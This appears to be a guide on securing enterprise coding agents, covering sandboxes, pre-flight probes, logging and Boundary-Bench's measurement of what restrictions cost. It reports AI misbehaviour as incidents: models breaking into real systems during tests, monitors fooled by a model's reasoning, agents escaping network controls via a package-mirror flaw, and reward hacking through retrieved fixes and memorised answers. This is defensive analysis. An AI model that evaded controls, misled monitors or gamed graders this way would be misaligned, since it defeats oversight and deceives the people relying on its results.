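Copilot's settings apply only to people whose licence comes from the company, and none of these products can restrict a competing agent. A developer who installs a different agent, or uses one with a personal account, may not be covered by the policy at all. The company therefore needs controls that don't depend on the agent, such as access tokens with narrow permissions and limits on what staff can install.

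### Agents that keep running

A persistent agent, such as the well-known OpenClaw, may work for days and take tasks from chat messages or a schedule, often unsupervised. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes a setup that combines trusted control-plane services, Codex's sandbox, Auto-review, agent identity and monitoring. The May deployment already had a sandbox, a reviewer and logs. The November setup adds a separate identity for the agent and trusted services outside it.

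A control plane assigns work and grants permissions, and the OpenClaw documentation explains why it should be separate from the part of the system that does the work. In most harnesses, one process holds the agent loop, the chat connections, the credentials and the shell. Putting that process in a virtual machine protects the rest of the computer, but the credentials are still in the same VM as the shell. An attacker who takes over the shell may therefore find something valuable without leaving the VM.

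OpenClaw can instead keep credentials and policy in a trusted program called the Gateway and run commands elsewhere. This applies the idea behind Anthropic's Git proxy to the whole agent. But according to the project, sandboxing is off by default, so a company that installs OpenClaw without changing its settings doesn't get the full benefit of the design.

With a separate identity, the agent logs in to services as itself, not as the developer who started it. The company can then give it fewer permissions than the developer has and can cancel its access without locking the developer out. Services can also distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's.

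When OpenAI announced that it would acquire Ona, whose technology runs agents inside a customer's own cloud, it said customers need to control where agents run, what they can access, how far their credentials extend, how the company logs their activity and how their work gets reviewed. Running agents in its own cloud lets a company apply its existing network limits to them, but also makes it responsible for setting those limits correctly.

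### Written policies and enforced ones

"Developers must not run agents with full access" is a written policy, which works if people remember it and choose to follow it. The list of permitted modes in `requirements.toml` makes the same rule an enforced policy, because Codex won't run in the forbidden mode. PocketOS's safety rules and the freeze on Jason Lemkin's Replit project were only written policies.

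A rule in a settings file isn't always enforced. An administrator can misspell the name of a setting, save the file in the wrong place or send it to a program that doesn't support it. The developer may also be logged in to an account that the policy doesn't cover. In each case, agents run without the rule even though the company appears to be enforcing it.

A settings validator checks a configuration file for errors. It can catch some of these mistakes, including broken formatting, unknown names and values of the wrong type, before the file reaches anyone's laptop. GitHub also has a page where administrators can confirm that Copilot's managed configuration is active. Neither check shows that a forbidden action will fail on a particular machine, because a valid file can allow the wrong domain and an active setting can leave another way to perform the forbidden action.

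### Testing the limits before the agent starts

The most direct check is to attempt forbidden actions and see what happens. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, introduce Boundary-Bench, which tests coding agents in hardened environments, where network, file and privilege restrictions apply together. Before each agent starts, Boundary-Bench runs a set of small tests called pre-flight probes. There are three kinds, and a company could adapt them as follows:

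| Probe | Example on a company machine | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Write outside the permitted folders; connect to a blocked site | Both attempts fail |
| Adversarial | Try the same connection from a nested shell, from a child process or by numeric address | Every attempt fails |
| Enablement | Edit a project file; download a library from an allowed site | Both attempts succeed |

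Direct probes aren't enough to test a sandbox. The network block in OpenAI's first Windows sandbox was "only advisory" because programs could ignore its proxy settings. A probe using an ordinary tool would have failed to connect, so the sandbox would have seemed to work, but an adversarial probe that ignored those settings would have exposed the flaw.

Enablement probes catch the opposite error, a policy that blocks ordinary work. A machine with no network connection passes every test of forbidden connections, but nobody can install a library on it. Developers will look for ways around such a policy, and in a benchmark it would make a capable agent look incompetent.

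A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the limit it tests, such as the blocked site being down. Boundary-Bench's proxy returns a specific error for a blocked domain, and the firewall refuses connections that skip the proxy. A company's probes could look for those exact responses, or try the same site from an unrestricted machine for comparison.

Probes check whether a policy is enforced, so they can miss gaps in the policy itself. Boundary-Bench's strictest policy prevents agents from changing protected files but lets them read files everywhere. Its probes could all pass on a machine where the agent can read the developer's SSH keys. A company that wants to protect those keys has to block access to them and then add a probe that tries to read them.

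### Why a failed check should stop the run

When a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the attempt and starts again in a fresh sandbox. It also stops if it can't apply one of the restrictions, which engineers call failing closed. A system that fails open would log a warning and let the agent start.

Developers usually want to get on with the task by the time a warning appears, so they may just dismiss it. The agent would then keep working without a functioning sandbox, even though someone may have granted it broad command rules or turned off its prompts because they were relying on the sandbox.

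Stopping disrupts little when the environment is disposable, since a new one may take only seconds to start. It is more disruptive on a laptop, where a faulty probe could leave a developer without an agent for the afternoon. The agent could still answer questions while the sandbox is unavailable but refuse to run commands until the probes pass, as in Cowork's later desktop version.

### When people believed the network was closed

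Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows what can happen when nobody catches such a failure. Claude models broke into real systems during security tests rather than ordinary company coding. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

The false statement about isolation seems to have affected the models' reasoning as well as the engineers' precautions. One model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it realised its mistake, though Anthropic's reruns suggest that this was partly luck. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the network allowed the connection.

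Both errors could matter to a company that writes "you are in a sandbox" in an agent's standing instructions. If the sandbox is off, that sentence gives the agent a reason to discount signs that its actions have real effects. The company should probably leave the sentence out unless a probe has confirmed that the sandbox is on.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Testing one outside connection before the model started would have taken seconds and very likely revealed the problem.

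A sandbox that passes a probe at the start may not stay isolated for the next 34 hours, because someone may change the network or the agent may find a flaw. For long runs, a company could repeat the probes periodically and stop the agent if the sandbox fails one. Anthropic describes secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI reached a similar view after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and that it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

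### What logs can establish afterwards

Ordinary security software can record that a process started, a file changed or a program attempted a connection, but OpenAI notes that such records rarely show why these events happened. Codex can log the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool call results, MCP server use and the connections that the proxy allowed or refused.

When the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, the server would have recorded a deletion request from the developer's account. The agent's log would include the developer's request to "clean up old branches", so an investigator could judge whether the agent had exceeded it. If an automated reviewer was involved, the log could also include the reviewer's decision.

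At OpenAI, a second AI agent reads these records when security software raises an alert. It tries to determine whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a real incident, and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI also uses the records to see how often the sandbox blocks or interrupts people, which can reveal a badly chosen limit before developers start working around it.

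Logs are much weaker evidence of what a model intended. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' written reasoning. They would have missed the most serious of its incidents because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. An AI agent that reviews logs may make the same mistake, so it should give more weight to the commands a coding agent ran and their results than to the coding agent's explanations.

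Records also help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic didn't find a fourth incident, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity. Most companies will have far fewer transcripts, but they could easily make the same mistake by leaving out one group of machines.

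The logs should go to a system that the agent can't write to, because an agent with a developer's full access could probably alter or delete logs on the developer's laptop, even by accident during a clean-up.

### The privacy cost of recording prompts

OpenAI's published configuration turns on the recording of users' prompts, which can contain customer records, pasted passwords and remarks about colleagues. Copying prompts into a central log exposes this material to more people and gives thieves another target. The log could also end up containing secrets that the company tries to keep away from its agents.

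Managers may also want the data for other purposes. GitHub (2026) gives Copilot administrators session counts and message totals for the VS Code Agents window, and activity data for individual users. These figures help a company see whether people use a tool it pays for, but they are a poor measure of anyone's work. Employees who expect their managers to read their prompts may also move to personal accounts, where the company has no logs and sets no limits.

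Codex has a separate setting for recording prompts, so a company can leave them out and still record commands, approvals and blocked connections. Those records would be enough to establish what an agent did and which limits stopped it. Without the prompt, though, it would often be hard to tell an overeager action from one the developer asked for. One compromise is to record prompts only for agents with access to production, delete them after a few weeks, and let only the security team read them, and only during an investigation. Staff should know about the recording before they write any prompts.

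## What restrictions cost in success, time and money

A policy that stops dangerous actions will also stop some useful ones. Boundary-Bench (Davidovich et al., August 2026) measures this loss by giving agents the same tasks under increasingly strict policies, and it checks each policy with its pre-flight probes.

### Twelve agents under three policies

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs such as compiling a program, setting up a web server or training a small text classifier. Software tests grade each result. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 runs.

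| Level | Administrator rights | Network | Files the agent can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Open | All |
| Non-root | No | Open | Those open to an ordinary user |
| NIST-derived high | No, with extra barriers to gaining them | 205 allowed domains | A small set of working folders |

The strictest level is named after a catalogue of security controls by NIST, the US standards agency. Davidovich and colleagues adapted its list of allowed domains from the default list for Claude Code on the web, which includes the main code-hosting sites and package registries. They added none for particular tasks. Agents can write to the project folder, temporary folders and the harness's cache, but system folders and most of the home folder are read-only. The agents get no explanation of these limits and see only ordinary errors, such as a refused connection.

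The models were current in mid-2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna ran in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 ran in Claude Code. xAI's Grok 4.5 ran in the company's Grok Build. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7 Max and MiniMax M3 ran in the Terminus-2 harness.

At the strictest level, every pair solved fewer tasks and cost more than in the control condition. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least (7.1 percentage points), but its cost rose the most (167.3%). Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most (18.3 points), while its cost rose by 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose the least (16.0%), but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

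Average success across the 12 pairs was 73.7% in the control condition, 61.4% at the non-root level and 59.4% at the strictest level. Removing administrator rights accounts for about six sevenths of the loss. That share is probably exaggerated, because many installations need both administrator rights and a writable system folder, and their failures are counted at the non-root level, which comes first. The later limits affected cost more clearly than success. Running all 89 tasks once with Grok 4.5 cost $46 in the control condition, $82 without administrator rights and $123 at the strictest level.

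### How agents fail when something is blocked

Seven tasks turned out to be impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, the runs ended as follows:

| Result | Control | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Timeout | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Early stop | 2.4% | 2.7% |

A timeout is a failed run that used at least 95% of the task's time limit, and an early stop is a failed run that ended unusually quickly for that task. Timeouts make up about 59% of the additional failures, and wrong solutions make up about 37%.

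This pattern is expensive for a company because a timeout uses up a full run, and a wrong solution can cost much more if nobody notices it. If an agent instead stops early and reports the obstacle, a developer can grant access or do that step by hand. The mix of timeouts and wrong solutions also depends on the product. Almost all the additional failures in the Codex pairs were wrong solutions, while the models in Terminus-2 accounted for most of the additional timeouts. Longer time limits would therefore probably do little for a company that uses Codex.

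To see where the extra money went, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, both with and without restrictions. When the agent had to build the CompCert compiler, restrictions left its success rate at 84% but raised the median cost by a factor of 2.9. When it had to train an image classifier, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed nearly all the added cost to workarounds, such as building blocked tools from source code or looking for substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

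Agents also repeated requests that the policy had already refused. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records at the strictest level, a third met at least one refusal, and network requests made up 90.5% of all refusals. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals, compared with 1.4 refusals for runs that hit a privilege limit. Some of these repeats come from package installers, which retry automatically, so the count doesn't show how often the model itself retried.

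### Seven impossible tasks and five faulty graders

Six of the seven impossible tasks explicitly require the agent to write to a location that the policy makes read-only. Two need a program in a system folder, two need Python packages available to the whole machine, and two need configuration and logs in system folders. The seventh needs a file available only from Hugging Face, which isn't on the list of allowed domains.

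The headline results count these tasks as failures. Without them, the drop in success ranges from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. The larger headline figures are more relevant to a company whose agents have to install software for a whole machine. Other companies can often avoid the conflict by asking the agent to put the program in the project folder.

Five graders rejected valid work because they checked for something the task didn't require. One task asked the agent to build SQLite, a database program, and make it available as a command. Agents built it in the folder specified in the task, but the grader checked only the folder where an administrator would normally install a command. The original grader passed none of the 36 restricted runs, and a corrected version passed 29. Correcting a second grader raised its passes from 0 to 7 of 36, and the other three corrections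 changed nothing. The headline results use the original graders, so they overstate the average loss by at most about 1.1 points (36 of 3,204 runs).

One grader, by contrast, passed a run that should have failed. The task that needed the Hugging Face file asked for a count of the tokens in a dataset, and 13 runs passed by submitting the exact number. According to the records, the agent in one of these runs never obtained the dataset. The model may have memorised the answer, and the grader checked only whether the number appeared in a file.

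### Losses concentrate where the usual solution breaks

Terminal-Bench includes a reference solution for each task. Davidovich and colleagues ran these solutions under the strictest policy, without an agent. The solutions still worked on 50 tasks but failed on 32, so the researchers wrote new ones for those 32 that obeyed the policy.

| Tasks | Success under control | Success at strictest level | Average cost compared with control |
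|---|---|---|---|
| Usual solution still works (50) | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| Usual solution breaks (32) | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

The two groups were about equally hard without restrictions, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. The 2-point fall in the first group could easily be chance. The second group accounts for 83.5% of the additional failures.

A statistics task from the second group shows how this happens. It needs an R package, but CRAN, the usual source, is not on the list of allowed domains. Agents tried one mirror after another until they found the package in an Ubuntu repository, and they nearly always calculated the right results. But each agent installed the package where only its own script could find it. Every run failed because the grader opened a fresh R session, which couldn't load the package. A colleague who tried to continue the work would have had the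 same problem.

Before introducing a policy, a company could take some recently completed jobs and run their usual installation, build and test commands under the proposed limits, without paying for an agent. If those commands work, Boundary-Bench suggests that agents will do nearly as well as before. If they fail, the company can expect higher bills and more failures unless it changes the environment.

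### The cost of a solved task

A percentage increase in total cost leaves out the tasks that the agent no longer solves. The cost per solved task includes both effects:

> cost per solved task = total cost ÷ (89 × success rate)

The totals in the Boundary-Bench paper give these results for five of the models:

| Model | Success | Cost of 89 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | $0.21 → $0.32 |
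| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | $0.61 → $0.89 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | $0.63 → $1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | $1.74 → $2.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% → 65.2% | $215.26 → $290.11 | $3.12 → $5.00 |

Luna's total cost rose by only 16%, but its cost per solved task rose by about 55% because it solved fewer tasks. Grok 4.5 kept most of its success rate, but each solved task cost nearly three times as much.

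Without restrictions, Sol and Grok 4.5 had almost the same success rate and price. Under the strictest restrictions, their success rates were still nearly equal, but a solved task cost about twice as much with Grok 4.5. A company comparing them on an ordinary leaderboard would not have seen this difference in cost.

The harness can affect success more than the policy does. Davidovich and colleagues also ran Luna in Grok Build, where its success rate without restrictions was 34.5%, compared with 71.9% in Codex, a larger difference than any policy in the study caused.

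### How far the figures apply

All these results come from one benchmark, with three attempts at each task. Davidovich and colleagues caution against treating the differences between models as a ranking. They work for Accomplish AI, which also paid for the study. They ran every model at high reasoning effort, and their strictest policy is a composite of common restrictions, not one company's set-up.

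In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re report an audit that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They released the fixes as version 2.1, which Boundary-Bench used. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which recalibrates each task's time, processor and memory limits and has fewer timeouts than version 3.0.

Those limits can change scores considerably. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with uncapped resources than with strictly enforced limits. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. Boundary-Bench kept each task's resources the same at every policy level, so resource limits can't explain the whole loss in success. But agents that have to build their tools from source probably need more memory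 and time, so a company that allows more of both might see a smaller loss than Boundary-Bench did.

Restrictions can also lower a score by stopping agents from looking up the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs that programmers have already fixed. In 63% of its successes, the agent had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor hid the project's later history and restricted the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A company's own new bugs usually have no published fix to find, so the whole drop is not necessarily lost usefulness for the company. Boundary-Bench still allowed GitHub, so this problem probably affects it less, but its paper doesn't separate lost usefulness from lost access to answers.

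The most important limit is that Boundary-Bench measures what a policy costs but not how much harm it prevents, so a company has to estimate that separately.

### Comparing harm avoided with work lost

A restriction is worth having, on average, if the harm it prevents exceeds the work and money it costs. For each task an agent attempts:

> (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* > (*s₀* − *s₁*) × *V* + (*c₁* − *c₀*)

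The subscript 0 marks values without the restriction, and 1 marks values with it. *p* is the chance of a harmful incident, *L* is the loss from one incident, *s* is the success rate, *V* is the value of a solved task and *c* is the cost of an attempt, including the upkeep of the restriction.

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell by 9.7 points, and its cost per attempt rose from $0.51 to $0.66. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a solved task saves $40 of a developer's time, upkeep costs nothing and the restriction prevents one incident in every 2,000 tasks. The right-hand side is then 0.097 × $40 + $0.15, or about $4.03 per task.

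| | Disposable prototype | Production system |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one incident (invented) | $500 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm avoided per task | $0.25 | $50 |
| Lost work and added cost per task | $4.03 | $4.03 |
| Is the strict policy worth it? | No | Yes |

With these inputs, the strict policy pays for itself if an incident would cost more than about $8,100. The prototype result assumes that the agent has no valuable credentials or customer data and can't reach other systems. A prototype on a laptop that holds a production token therefore belongs in the other column. Even when a prototype meets these assumptions, a disposable container with no credentials may be worth using, since it gives up much less than the full policy.

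Lost work makes up $3.88 of the $4.03. Even Grok 4.5's large cost increase adds only $0.87 per attempt. At these prices, success rates matter more than model bills to a company whose developers' time is expensive.

The answer depends heavily on the chance of an incident, which is also the hardest input to estimate. If the restriction prevents one incident in 100,000 tasks, the expected harm avoided on the production system falls to $1 and the inequality no longer holds. But expected harm is an average, and if one incident could bankrupt a small firm, that firm may reasonably pay more for protection than the calculation suggests.

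The number of blocked actions isn't a good estimate of the harm avoided either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which blocking unsafe actions improved safety less when judged over whole tasks than action by action, because agents looked for another route to the same goal. The survey rates this evidence as very uncertain because nobody has independently replicated it, but the agents in Boundary-Bench responded to refusals in much the same way.

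The value of lost work is uncertain too. A failed task may cost less than *V* if a developer can fix it by approving one request, and much more if the agent's wrong solution reaches customers.

### Do fewer interruptions mean more work?

A sandbox can also save time by reducing approval prompts. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. Only about a third of requests on supported platforms used the sandbox at the time, and users may have turned it on for simpler jobs, which could explain some of the difference.

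Anthropic made a stronger claim about auto mode in August 2026, when it wrote that among adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). It did not explain how it calculated this figure or describe a control group.

At the time, people generally had to turn on auto mode themselves, and those who did may already have been more productive. As a hypothetical example, suppose heavy users of Claude Code produce ten pull requests a month and light users produce five, whatever mode they use. If 75% of auto mode users are heavy users, they average 8.75 pull requests. If 40% of everyone else are heavy users, they average 7. Auto mode users then produce 25% more, even though auto mode has no effect.

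Anthropic's figure could still be right. The true effect could even be larger, for example if the comparison group includes many people in `bypassPermissions` mode, who also work without prompts. Comparing the same developers before and after they switched to auto mode would be more convincing, though new models and projects could also affect the result. A company could get a much better answer by giving auto mode to randomly chosen teams for a month.

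Such a trial should measure more than the number of pull requests, because an agent that works without interruption may split its work into smaller changes or produce changes that colleagues have to send back. The company could also track accepted changes, time spent on review and faults found later. Because the reviewer misses some dangerous actions, extra output alone doesn't show that the mode is worth using.

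Cursor's figures on its own use of agents have the same weakness. Hogan and Saripalli write in *How we set up our cloud agent environment* that cloud agents produced about one in ten of the changes merged into the company's main codebase in December, and later more than half. They credit better working environments, but models also improved during those months.

### What earlier defences cost

Before Boundary-Bench, researchers had measured the drawbacks of enforced limits, usually for one fixed configuration. CaMeL (2025) defends against prompt injection by having a model write a program for the user's request before the model sees any untrusted tool output. Ordinary code then runs the program under fixed security rules. Davidovich and colleagues note that CaMeL lowered task success by several points. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL's token use with GPT-4o on AgentDojo,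 a benchmark for such attacks. The median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

Some of CaMeL's weaker performance came from poor documentation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the method to several agents working together, explains that the program has to handle a tool's output before the model has seen any. Each tool's description must therefore specify the structure of its output. AgentDojo's descriptions did not, so the researchers had to add this information to get reasonable results. They regard this as a modest job that a company does once for each set of tools.

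*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules and refuses any call that matches none. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model helps decide them by updating the list as the task proceeds. Davidovich and colleagues report that Progent largely preserved the agents' usefulness.

Limiting an agent's choice of tools may lower its success rate only slightly. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compared agents with different sets of tools and found pass rates within three percentage points of each other. The restriction mainly changed how the agents did the work and how much it cost. These older figures suggest that a limit has less of a downside when the agent still has a convenient way to do the job. They come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which defence is cheapest today.

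### Recovering lost usefulness

Boundary-Bench indirectly supports several adjustments. Its researchers wrote new solutions for the 32 broken tasks, showing that the work is still possible under the strictest policy. Most of the original solutions had failed because they tried to install something.

A company can build a machine image that contains the compilers, libraries and test tools its projects need. Agents then don't need administrator rights or a network connection to install them.

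*DoGBench* (2026) tests agents on updating software documentation without internet access. The sandbox blocked network requests in 73 of 683 reviewed runs, all on tasks where no agent had produced an acceptable change. In 63 of those 73, a correct change didn't need the network, and most of the blocked requests were for set-up or checking, such as installing dependencies or running a formatter. Preinstalled tools would have prevented many of the blocked requests, but they might not have made many of the runs succeed, since the agents could have written a correct change without them.

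Cursor's experience supports a larger benefit. In *What we've learned building cloud agents*, Ma calls a full development environment the biggest single factor in the quality of cloud agents' work. When something is missing from the environment, the agent usually produces slightly worse work rather than a clear error, so a company that looks only for crashes may not notice. This is a vendor's judgement from experience, not the result of a controlled test.

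Hogan and Saripalli found that preinstalling tools wasn't enough, because Cursor's build commands were so complicated. Skills explaining those commands helped only a little. A single program, `anydev`, which starts all the services and restarts long-running builds when necessary, helped more. A company might get more from simplifying its commands than from documenting them.

Preinstalled environments need regular rebuilding, or their libraries become outdated. Cursor reports that rebuilding only the changed parts makes builds 70% faster when a saved copy is available. Cursor also keeps build secrets out of the environment the agent later runs in.

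No image can contain every package an agent might need. An **internal package mirror** is a server inside the company that holds copies of public packages, so agents can install new ones without access to the public internet.

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) shows why a package mirror is useful. Its researchers wanted to stop agents from finding test data online, but blocking all network access would also have prevented the agents from installing packages. Instead, they turned off the search tool and told the agents in the prompt not to use the internet. They acknowledge that enforcing isolation in the sandbox would have been more robust. A mirror would have let them block the internet and still allow installations. Jain's stricter test set-up does something similar, with a proxy that allows connections only to package registries.

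The package mirror becomes part of the boundary, so the company has to secure it as carefully as the sandbox. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Grades the Agent?* that agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident got past network controls by exploiting flaws in a package mirror they were allowed to use. The company should patch the mirror promptly, give agents read-only access and block the mirror's own connections to anything it doesn't need.

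The reference solutions in Boundary-Bench used 30 outside domains, and the general allowlist covered only 9 of them. The network limit alone still made only one task impossible, because agents could find nearly everything else through another allowed site. Adding the missing domains would therefore mostly save the time and money that agents spent on workarounds. In the R example, allowing CRAN might also have led agents to install the package normally, though they would still have needed somewhere to put it.

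A task-specific list can also be shorter than a general one. Boundary-Bench's 205 domains include code-hosting sites and cloud storage, where an agent could upload stolen data. A statistics job might need only a package mirror and one data source. Houlamy and colleagues gave each task in SplitBench, a system for grading agents, its own list of permitted destinations. They did this to stop cheating and didn't measure whether it improves success. For a company, the main work is writing and maintaining the lists, so they make more sense for repeated jobs than for a one-off request.

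**Clear explanations of limits.** The agents in Boundary-Bench had to work out the policy from error messages. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agents often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. They changed the harness to describe the sandbox in advance, name the limit that caused each failure and sometimes suggest that the agent request permission. They report that agents then recovered from failures much better and scores on an internal benchmark improved "significantly", though they give no numbers. This change takes little effort and doesn't weaken the sandbox.

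Losing administrator rights accounted for most of the success lost in Boundary-Bench. A company could restore these rights inside a disposable virtual machine (VM) that contains no valuable credentials and connects only through a proxy outside it, so that the agent could install system software there. The rights would make it easier for hostile code to attack the boundary itself, so this setup suits a company's own code better than untrusted packages. Boundary-Bench didn't test this combination, but a company could test it cheaply by taking the jobs that failed under its normal policy and rerunning them in such a VM.
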